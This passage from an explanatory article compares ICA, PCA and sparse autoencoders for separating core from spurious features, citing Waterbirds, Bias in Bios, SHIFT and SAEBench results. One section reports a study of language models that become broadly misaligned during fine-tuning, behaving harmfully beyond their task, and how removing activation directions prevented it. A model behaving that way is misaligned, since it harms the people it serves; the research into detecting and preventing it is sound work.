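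A narrow exception arises when we know that two features are unrelated in a collection of images, but not which images have them. Suppose that a second clinic attaches colour patches to every other patient, regardless of diagnosis, and keeps no record of who received one. If we ran its images through a network trained on ISIC, ICA might be able to separate the patch from the lesion. But someone would already have to suspect that the network relies on the patches to know that this clinic's images are suitable.

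### What the conflict component could be used for

c − s is not one of the original features, but it could be useful because it marks the examples where the shortcut fails, and ICA finds it without background labels. It is +2 for waterbirds on land, −2 for landbirds on water and 0 for all other examples.

Together with the class label y, it also reveals the background. In the toy model y = c, so

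s = y − (c − s).

This suggests first running ICA on the unbalanced data and inferring the missing group labels from the conflict component, then using those labels to balance the groups or separate the features. This procedure works perfectly in the toy model.

PCA also returns c − s, but as the component with the least variance, so in a representation with thousands of units it could be lost among many other low-variance directions. ICA has an advantage here because it selects axes by the shape of the data's distribution along them. A direction that contains only Gaussian noise has a kurtosis near 0 whatever its variance, while a clean conflict component has a kurtosis of 17.

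Noise quickly reduces this advantage. If the readings of c and s each contain independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the excess kurtosis of c − s falls from 17 to about 1.4. Flagging every example where the readings differ by more than 1 catches 92% of the conflicts, but also 16% of the ordinary examples. Because ordinary examples are much more common, only about a quarter of the flagged examples are real conflicts. That is still almost five times their share of the data, so the flags could help a person decide which images to inspect first.

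Other rare features also produce high kurtosis. For example, a photographer's watermark that appears in 5% of the images has an excess kurtosis of 15, almost as high as the conflict component's. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at the flagged images or check whether the network often misclassifies them.

ICA also has a problem when a representation has more units than there are training images, as RegNetY's does on Waterbirds. There is then generally a direction along which one image has a different value and all the others share the same one. The excess kurtosis of that direction is close to the number of images, here about 4,800, so a search for the least Gaussian directions would find ones that isolate single images before it found ones for birds or backgrounds.

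Hyvärinen and Oja recommend reducing the number of dimensions with PCA first, which helps prevent this kind of overfitting. But PCA discards the directions with the least variance, and c − s may be among them. In Darbinyan and colleagues' experiment, keeping only 20 components of ResNet-50 hurt worst-group performance far more than average performance. The discarded components evidently held some of the information needed for the conflicting examples, so ICA applied afterwards could not have found it.

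## What has ICA recovered from real networks?

In the toy model, ICA separates two weakly correlated features but mixes two strongly correlated ones. Researchers have run ICA on word embeddings, language models and a few image models, and found many directions with clear meanings. But no published study seems to have tested whether it can separate a core feature from a spurious one, so the evidence is indirect.

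### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A model learns it from the words that tend to appear nearby. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings with 512 numbers per word, mostly on news and parliamentary text, and ran ICA on them. They used a word intruder test to evaluate the components. A judge sees the four words at one extreme of a component, mixed with a fifth word from elsewhere, and has to pick out the fifth.

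The intruder test covered both ends of every component, which makes 1,024 tests. Human judges found the intruder in about 426 tests for ICA and 317 for the original dimensions, against 205 expected by chance. GPT-3.5 found it in 467 tests for ICA, 292 for the original dimensions and 274 for PCA. Most ICA components have a clear meaning at only one end, so finding the intruder in about half the tests is close to the best possible score.

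Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages. In their English embeddings, "ferrari" scores high on one component for cars and on another for Italian things. Many components could be paired across languages, but the pairing was far from complete. When they used it to translate English words into five other languages, the top answer was right 19% of the time with one set of embeddings and 43% with another. A mapping learned from known translations reached 85% and 79%, while PCA stayed below 3%.

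Cars and Italian things are easy to separate because most words related to one are unrelated to the other. When two things are associated, a component can capture that association. For example, one of Musil and Mareček's components collects the surnames of famous people called David. The components are not fully independent, and *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) uses the remaining dependence to study how their meanings are related.

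### A weak baseline for sparse autoencoders

In 2023, researchers began using sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models, comparing them with ICA and other methods. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early post from this work, scored directions automatically. One language model described what activates a direction, and another used the description to predict its activations on other text. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, ICA's directions scored no better than single neurons.

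*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of score to features from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. ICA scored highest among the alternatives to the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder scored clearly higher than ICA in the early layers but only matched it in layer 4. Interpretability correlated weakly and positively with kurtosis, which Cunningham and colleagues offer as an explanation for ICA's relative success.

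The comparison put ICA at a disadvantage. ICA was slow, so Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to only about 4 million residual-stream activations. In a comment on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, the post announcing the paper, a team member explains that they found no working GPU version and used 10 to 50 times less data for ICA than for the autoencoders. The team member also suggests that a better implementation might beat their ICA baseline.

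### Making FastICA work on language models

Liu and Han (2026) built such an implementation in *ICA Lens*. They applied it to the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations from each layer. By comparison, they report that each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, took 4 to 16 billion tokens (words or word fragments) to train.

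Standard FastICA often fails on this kind of data. Liu and Han made three changes:

1. **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. A few tokens produce extremely long activations, which would otherwise have a large influence on the fit.
2. **A looser stopping rule.** FastICA normally accepts a result only when every component has almost stopped moving between steps. If this fails, Liu and Han accept a layer once 95% of its components have settled, and mark the rest as unstable.
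3. **Fewer components for hard layers.** They first ask for as many components as the layer has dimensions. If the fit still fails, they halve the number and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed with one million activations, before the third change.

| Activations | All components settled | 95% settled is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
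| Normalised | 8 | 10 |

Normalisation accounts for six of the eight additional layers, and the looser rule accounts for the other two. Together, these changes cut the total number of steps by 21.5%. The third change deals with the two layers that still failed.

Passing only means that the search converged. Nine layers passed the strict rule with 1,000 normalised activations, one more than with a million. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so ICA fitted to 1,000 of them will probably find directions that isolate single tokens, just as it would isolate single images in a small set.

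Normalisation could also make separation harder. ICA assumes that features add up, but normalisation divides each feature's contribution by a length that depends on all the other features, so features that add up in the network generally no longer do so afterwards. Liu and Han acknowledge that normalisation discards information about length, but point to their later tests as evidence that the components are still useful.

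### What the components respond to

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction on the same normalised activations. Kurtosis was close to 0 for random directions, higher for directions from public sparse autoencoders, and highest for ICA directions in all three models. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mainly confirms that the search worked. The autoencoder result is more informative, because autoencoders are not trained to maximise kurtosis. Both methods seem to favour features that are absent from most tokens and strong in a few.

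The two-valued features of the toy model are at the other extreme, with a kurtosis of −2. Liu and Han labelled a random sample of 150 components. Only one had negative kurtosis, and they could not interpret it. ICA's success with rare features of text is therefore weak evidence that it can recover features that divide a dataset roughly in half, such as bird type and background in a balanced version of Waterbirds.

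They also measured how much preceding text each component depends on. They took a token that strongly activates the component, cut the text to that token alone, and restored earlier tokens one at a time, up to 11 tokens in total, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less text, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The most non-Gaussian components therefore often detect a word or short phrase. For example, one in GPT-2 Small with a kurtosis of 298 responds to "after". Components that respond to a topic or writing style tend to have lower kurtosis.

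Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each model to find out how many a person can interpret. For each, an annotator looked at strongly activating examples, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
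| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The test sentences make these labels more convincing than a list of top examples would. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game and 0.2 on a sentence with almost the same structure about when to leave a dinner. A second annotator then wrote new tests for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

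However, Liu and Han labelled the components themselves, and the second annotator saw the first label before testing it. The sample also left out components that had not settled. Nobody labelled PCA, autoencoder or random directions by the same procedure, so the 85% success rate is not evidence that ICA's components are easier to interpret than those directions.

A unit can also mix several features and still get a clear label, as the toy unit c + 0.9s could. A component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small responds to "bank" and stays active through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", so Liu and Han reasonably call it a financial component. But it may combine several features that usually occur together, and only sentences where some of these features occur without the others would show this.

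### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

If ICA and sparse autoencoders find the same direction despite working differently, that is some evidence that the direction is not an artefact of either method. For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the most similar autoencoder direction in the same layer, measuring similarity by absolute cosine (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). Most components had a moderate match.

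The listed examples for GPT-2 Small range from 0.10 for a component that detects "water", through 0.44 for "after", to 0.75 for a kind of repetition. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a best match of about 0.15 among 30,000 other random directions, so the match for "after" is well above chance but the one for "water" is not. Across the examples from all three models, the matching autoencoder entry was inactive on the text that most activated the ICA component when the overlap was low, and active otherwise.

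One of the closer matches seems to combine two correlated features. An ICA component in Gemma, labelled "female-centered narrative", has a cosine of 0.73 with an autoencoder entry that Liu and Han tested on three sentences:

| Sentence | Activation of the autoencoder entry |
|---|---|
| A woman who is passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese | 99.5 |
| The same sentence about a man | 77.0 |
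| A man who is passionate about cars, football and video games | 40.8 |

Changing the person's gender lowers the activation by 22.5, and changing the interests lowers it by another 36. Liu and Han take this as evidence that the entry represents a gendered narrative. The entry could equally represent a mixture of gender and the interests stereotypically associated with it. Three sentences are too few to decide, and Liu and Han tested the autoencoder's entry, not the ICA component. Still, agreement between two methods does not guarantee that a direction is pure, since both can pick up the same correlation.

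### Can a few components predict a concept?

Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The first, sparse probing, measures whether a few entries contain enough information to recognise a concept. For each concept, such as whether a news article is about world affairs, the test ranks all entries by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples. It then trains a linear classifier on the top k entries and measures its accuracy on new text. ICA components can be positive or negative, so Liu and Han counted the positive and negative sides of each component as separate entries.

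Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. In one layer of Gemma, it also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries. Its advantage over PCA is good evidence that non-Gaussian shape is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

This test measures quality fairly reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. On concepts that the autoencoders were large enough to learn, their probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely their directions matched the true ones.

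But sparse probing does not penalise mixing when the test data have the same correlations as the training data. In the toy model, an entry for the background alone would score 95% as a detector of waterbirds.

### Can removing components change one concept and spare the rest?

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures what happens when some entries are removed. It uses texts sorted into classes, such as biographies by profession, and works as follows:

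1. Train one linear classifier (a probe) for each class.
2. For a target class, find the N entries most associated with it and set them to zero.
3. Measure how much each probe's performance falls.

The score is

TPP = fall for the target class's probe − average fall for the other probes.

In all three models, ICA did better than public autoencoders when N was small or medium. With ICA, the target probe worsened quickly while the other probes changed little. As N grew, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes overtook ICA. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. GPT-2 Small has at most 768 ICA components per layer, or 1,536 sides, so removing 500 sides would take away almost a third of them. Removing 500 entries from the public autoencoder's dictionary of more than 29,000 would take away less than 2%.

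Chanin's audit casts doubt on this result, particularly at small N. Repeating the test five times on one autoencoder with N = 50 gave an average score of 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the artificial activations, the correlation between TPP and the match to the true features was −0.03 at N = 10, 0.46 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500. Scores at N = 50 and above also fell during training in every autoencoder Chanin tracked, which would mean, if the scores were valid, that training made the autoencoders worse. Chanin recommends against using TPP at all.

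ICA led in three models, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the result, but a systematic flaw in the test could. Liu and Han cite the audit and say that TPP should not be interpreted in isolation.

Even a reliable version of TPP would not show whether ICA separates core from spurious features, because TPP compares mutually exclusive classes. Suppose one entry mixes "nurse" with "female". Removing it would damage the probe for nurses and might barely affect the probes for other professions, which would give a high score. SAEBench has a separate test for removing a spurious cue, but Liu and Han did not run it on ICA.

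### The limit on the number of components

Standard ICA cannot return more components than the activations have dimensions. If a network represents more features than that, some must share a component or be left out, however good the fit is. Liu and Han therefore present ICA as a quick first look at a model, followed by a sparse autoencoder where finer detail is worth the extra effort. They also suggest trying versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions.

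This limit may not matter for finding one strong shortcut. ICA fails on the toy model's training data because the features are correlated, so extra components would not help there.

### No test on Waterbirds or similar data

No published study appears to have run ICA on the representations of a network trained on Waterbirds, ISIC or similar data and then measured worst-group accuracy. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applied ICA to the 100 image patches that most excite each neuron in an image network. This shows what kinds of picture a neuron responds to, but it is not a search for new directions in the network's activations.

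Researchers have run such a test on other ways of splitting up a representation. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites a representation from CLIP as a short list of named concepts. Removing concepts related to land backgrounds, such as "bamboo", raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%. Someone had to know which concepts belonged to the background, as they would with ICA's components.

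The closest ICA study is an image experiment by Yamagiwa and colleagues. They passed 100 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through five pretrained networks, including a ResNet-18 and a small RegNetY, and took the representation just before the final layer. They ran ICA on each network separately, then paired components across networks by how closely their values agreed on the same photographs. The ICA components matched well, and better than PCA components did.

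This shows that ICA can find repeatable directions in image classifiers, but not that those directions separate an object from its background. Suppose two networks mix c and s in different proportions. On the toy model's training data, ICA would return c + s and c − s for both, because whitening removes the difference in proportions, so the components would match perfectly even though each still mixes c and s. Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrated each component with its highest-scoring ImageNet classes, but this doesn't rule out mixing, because a component that combined hummingbirds with bird feeders could also have "hummingbird" at the top of its list.

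## Do sparse autoencoders separate correlated concepts better?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that only a few features are active in any one input. Unlike ICA, it does not require features to be independent, so the correlation between bird and background does not violate its assumptions. An SAE can also learn many more directions than a representation has units. Neither property guarantees that each direction will represent a single feature, and when two features are strongly correlated, an SAE can reach a lower loss by merging them.

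### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes an activation for each entry in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i),

where x is the representation and w_i and b_i are learned. Researchers call these entries latents. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the representation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b,

where d_i is the direction of latent i, with length 1, and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

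‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance. The sparsity assumption suits text because most concepts are absent from most sentences, but it suits Waterbirds less well because every image has one of only two backgrounds.

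### When merging is the sparser solution

The toy model shows how a correlation affects the sparsity penalty. Let the bird feature be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let the water feature be 1 for water and 0 for land. Each feature has its own unit. Both features are active in 47.5% of images, neither in another 47.5%, and exactly one in the remaining 5%. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct every image perfectly.

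| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| "waterbird"; "water" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "waterbird on water"; "waterbird on land"; "landbird on water" | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The second dictionary has the smaller penalty, so an SAE with three latents does better by learning the groups than by learning the features. Nobody could then remove the background alone by deleting a latent, because deleting "waterbird on water" would also remove the evidence for the bird in 95% of waterbird images.

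Merging two latents reduces total activation in images that contain both features. In such an image, separate latents have a total activation of 2, whereas a merged latent has an activation of √2. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs coincide in only 0.01% of them, so merging them would barely reduce the total across all inputs, but a core feature and its shortcut coincide very often. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites earlier work on the same tendency, in which an SAE may learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

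### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

If a dictionary has too few latents, the reconstruction error can also cause features to merge, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They demonstrate it with an SAE in which a single latent has to reconstruct two perpendicular features. One feature, "bird", is active in 25% of inputs. The other, "duck", is active in a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the latent would track only "bird".

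Suppose instead that the latent points along cos θ × bird + sin θ × duck, and that its activation is the input's position along that direction. The average squared error is

0.20 × sin²θ + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2θ),

where the first term comes from birds that are not ducks and the second from ducks. A pure "bird" latent (θ = 0) has an error of 0.050. The minimum is 0.038, at an angle of about 13 degrees, where the latent contains 0.24 times as much "duck" as "bird". The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on this data also had a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because a little "duck" in the latent never makes it fire more often.

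The outcome depends on how the features are related:

- When they were independent, the latent learned only the first feature.
- When the second feature was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent mixed in a negative amount of it.
- When the second feature was twice as likely in the presence of the first (20% against 10%), the latent hedged under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one.

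With two latents, the SAE learned both of these correlated features correctly.

The toy model's correlation is much stronger. A single latent for the bird leaves an average error of 0.25, even if the constant b supplies the average amount of water. A latent halfway between bird and water leaves only 0.025. This halfway direction is also the first principal component, so a very narrow SAE mixes bird and water just as PCA does.

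Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a real language model by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, adding 64 latents to each and continuing training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. Hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tested. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for linking to style sheets.

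Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens another problem, feature absorption. For example, a latent for US cities may fail to activate on New York and Detroit because those cities have their own latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce absorption by forcing the smaller dictionaries to reconstruct the input on their own. But those smaller dictionaries hedge more. Chanin and colleagues improved several benchmark scores by adjusting the weight of each level, though they do not expect this to eliminate both problems.

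### How much correlation can SAEs tolerate?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on text in which they controlled the correlations. They used a grammar to generate sentences with four labelled concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other).

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present-tense, positive and scientific. Mueller and colleagues chose a pair of values, such as positive sentiment and science, and drew training sets from a pool of 382,884 sentences so that the correlation between the two values ranged from 0 to 1. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations, leaving the language models unchanged.

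The test set had 1,007 sentences and no built-in correlations between concepts. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the latent that correlated most strongly with it in the training data, then measured that latent's correlation with the concept in the test set. The average of these test correlations is the mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every concept has a latent that tracks it perfectly. A latent that represented "positive and scientific" would correlate strongly with a concept in training but less strongly in the test.

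Linear probes trained with the concept labels scored much higher than the SAEs. The probes and one SAE variant stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5. Above that, most methods got worse, including the probes. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of sentences, held steady until the correlation reached 1.

A supervised probe can fail to separate correlated concepts even when the data contain exceptions to the correlation. Mueller and colleagues say that, in theory, two examples in which the concepts do not vary together are enough to separate them. In practice, the probe probably mixes them because using both features keeps its weights small, which is the explanation Holstege and colleagues gave for image classifiers.

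The correlation in Waterbirds is 0.87, well within the range where most methods deteriorated. In the toy model, ICA also switched to mixed axes at a correlation of about 0.5, but the reason was specific to kurtosis, so the similar threshold is probably a coincidence.

The results may be too optimistic for a network that has learned a shortcut, because only the SAEs and probes learned from correlated sentences. The language models already encoded the concepts separately, since a probe for one concept was almost perfectly accurate on it and at chance on the others. A network trained on Waterbirds, however, is likely to mix the features itself.

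The experiment also tests sparsity less thoroughly than the number of SAE types suggests. The standard SAEs, which use a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty, had roughly half of their latents active on a typical input. The Top-K SAEs were much sparser, with about 2% of latents active for Pythia and less than 1% for Gemma.

### One concept, many latents

To find out what was keeping the scores low, Mueller and colleagues measured how important each latent was for predicting each concept. From these figures they computed two scores:

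- **Disentanglement** is 1 if a latent matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them.
- **Completeness** is 1 if a concept depends on only one latent and 0 if it depends equally on all of them.

Every kind of SAE scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents tracked one concept, but low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. A probe kept improving noticeably as it was given more latents, up to at least ten.

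Deleting the single best latent for a concept would therefore leave much of the concept in place. Le and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed patch-focused units from ResNet-18.

### Reading a concept and controlling it

High disentanglement suggests that changing a latent should affect only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, which means setting a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. For each concept value, they picked the latent with the largest estimated effect on it and set that latent to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the model's last layer then measured what had changed. The selectivity score is

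size of the change in the target / total size of the changes in values of other concepts.

The table gives average selectivity for the two most common kinds of SAE.

| SAE | Correlation in its training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A score of 0.30 means other concepts changed, in total, more than three times as much as the target. Some latents did much better, and the highest score was 1.21, for Top-K in Gemma. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference, so correlations in the SAE's training data cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

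One possible cause is that an SAE reads and writes with different weights. The encoder weights w_i determine when a latent is active, and the decoder direction d_i determines what it adds to the representation. Suppose that one unit holds c, another holds c + s, and later layers recover s by subtracting the first unit from the second. A latent that reads only the first unit tracks c perfectly. But if it also writes only to the first unit, adding 1 to that unit raises c by 1 and lowers s by 1. To change c alone, the latent would have to add 1 to both units.

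Even if a latent adds a direction that represents only "science", later layers may respond to it by making positive words more likely. Setting a latent to five times its maximum is also a large change that could affect other concepts by itself.

Mueller and colleagues found that steering two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The sum explained at least 93% of the variation in every case they report. They conclude that the latents act on separate parts of the representation, even though each one affects several concepts. The toy latent affects both c and s, and its effects would also add to those of any other latent, so additive effects are no evidence that a latent controls only one concept.

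In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report better control in a narrower task. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For comparison, they computed a direction for each name by averaging the activations for sentences with that name in a given role and subtracting the overall average. Some SAEs trained only on such sentences could edit the names about as well as these supervised directions. However, they did not vary how strongly the attributes were correlated, and they too found that SAEs tend to split one concept into many latents.

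### Deleting spurious latents by hand

If a concept is spread over many latents, a person can try to find and delete all the important ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called SHIFT and tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B.

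SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each latent were zero, using the slope of the output with respect to that latent. Keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each latent and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased data.

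The first step selected 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Method | Pythia, average | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, average | Gemma, worst group |
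|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random latents removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

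With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The original classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time in Pythia and 81.9% in Gemma. After SHIFT and retraining, they matched it about 52% of the time, close to chance. Retraining on the biased data did not restore the shortcut because the linear layer could no longer use the deleted gender latents.

Removing neurons worked much worse, even though Marks and colleagues used balanced data with gender labels to choose them. The neurons that contributed most to predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession. When the researchers tried to choose neurons by hand, they could interpret almost none of them, so they gave up.

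Before retraining, SHIFT did worse on Gemma than a method that gave the classifier only a list of how similar each biography was to various named concepts. That method reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT. SHIFT's deletions had evidently damaged the evidence for profession in Gemma as well, and retraining repaired most of the damage.

SHIFT succeeded with a correlation of 1, whereas most methods in Mueller and colleagues' experiment deteriorated above 0.5. This is probably because Marks and colleagues used SAEs trained on large collections of general text, which presumably mention many female professors and male nurses. The language models had also learned from general text, and only the final linear layer learned from the biased biographies. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can remove a shortcut if the two features vary separately in the SAE's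 training data, but not that it could separate two features that always occurred together there.

Gender and profession matched the training labels equally well, so the human judgement in step 2 also adds information that the training set lacks. But the person did not need to suspect gender in advance, because the relevant latents appeared in the list from step 1.

### Can a benchmark score the removal?

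SHIFT takes a person's time for every classifier, which makes it impractical for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated it as a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). One version replaces the person with a language model. A faster version uses gender labels and works as follows:

1. Train one probe for profession on the biased data, and another for gender.
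2. Rank the latents by their contribution to the gender probe, and set the top N to zero.
3. Measure the profession probe's accuracy on balanced data.

The score is

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a probe trained on profession − original accuracy).

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the removal recovered all the lost accuracy. The formula gives SHIFT without retraining a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia, using the average accuracies in the table.

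*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used the test to compare SAEs from a collection of over 200. It added a second dataset, made up of Amazon reviews, with product category as the intended label and sentiment as the spurious one. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on Gemma-2-2B at the usual levels of sparsity but had no advantage on Pythia-160M. For most other designs, the score fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

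The researchers suspect that larger dictionaries do worse because they isolate concepts less well. Another possible explanation is that larger dictionaries spread a concept over more latents, so removing a fixed number of latents deletes less of it. But the larger dictionaries still did worse when the researchers varied the number removed.

Chanin's 2026 audit gives reasons to doubt such rankings. As with targeted probe perturbation, the SCR scores of four SAEs fell during training at N = 500. At N = 10, the scores of two of the four still fell.

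On Chanin's artificial activations, the rank correlation between an SAE's SCR score and how well it matched the true features was 0.65 at N = 10, −0.15 at N = 100 and −0.64 at N = 500. At N = 10, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary built from the true features. Random variation was fairly small, so averaging over more runs would not solve the problem.

The requirement to delete exactly N latents may be part of the cause. If an SAE has one perfect latent for the spurious feature, the test at N = 10 also deletes nine others, which may carry useful information. An SAE that spreads the spurious feature over ten latents avoids this damage. In the toy model, a dictionary of "waterbird" and "water" would score perfectly at N = 1, but at N = 2 the test would delete "waterbird" too. This would also explain why better SAEs score worse as N grows, although Chanin did not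 test this explanation.

Chanin advises against using SCR, but researchers still use it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, uses it to evaluate SAEs, with N from 2 to 100. The audit does not undermine the SHIFT results in the same way, because Marks and colleagues let a person decide how many latents to delete and measured the repaired classifier's accuracy directly instead of using a score to rank SAEs.

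### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Researchers can hide an unwanted concept from a network while it learns, rather than repair the network after it has learned a shortcut. They find a direction for the concept and subtract each activation's component along it throughout fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. In the toy model, the first training step changes the weights on c and s in the ratio 1 to 0.9. If the representation no longer contains s, the weight on s doesn't change and the unit learns only c.

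*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea on language models that become broadly misaligned during fine-tuning, meaning they behave harmfully well beyond the task they were trained on. Removing a small set of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented the misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left 27.5% of answers misaligned.

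The removed directions overlapped with a direction for the model's usual behaviour as an assistant, so the intervention might have worked by disrupting that behaviour. But after the researchers excluded the overlap, the misalignment rate was 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without the intervention. Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect.

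In the toy model, this approach works only if the removed direction does not mix the two features. Removing the first principal component, c + s, would leave only c − s, and the network could no longer tell waterbirds on water from landbirds on land. An SAE latent for "waterbird on water" points in the same direction, so removing it would have the same effect. SAE directions are therefore safer to remove than PCA directions only if the SAE has not merged the features.

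*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of direction on finished text embeddings, without fine-tuning. It tests three methods for removing unwanted information, such as a document's language or source, without using labels for it. One removes the first principal component. Another clusters the documents and removes the information that distinguishes the clusters. The third trains an SAE and removes information along the 32 latents most closely related to those clusters.

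All three methods improved the embeddings on average for tasks such as finding related documents, and the more complex methods did not necessarily beat the simple ones. In two collections of Swiss legal texts, clustering worked as well as removal using the true language labels.

Those legal collections suit simple methods because each item appears in German, French and Italian. This makes language a strong feature that is uncorrelated with content, and PCA can isolate such features.

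## Can a classifier be made robust without separating the features?

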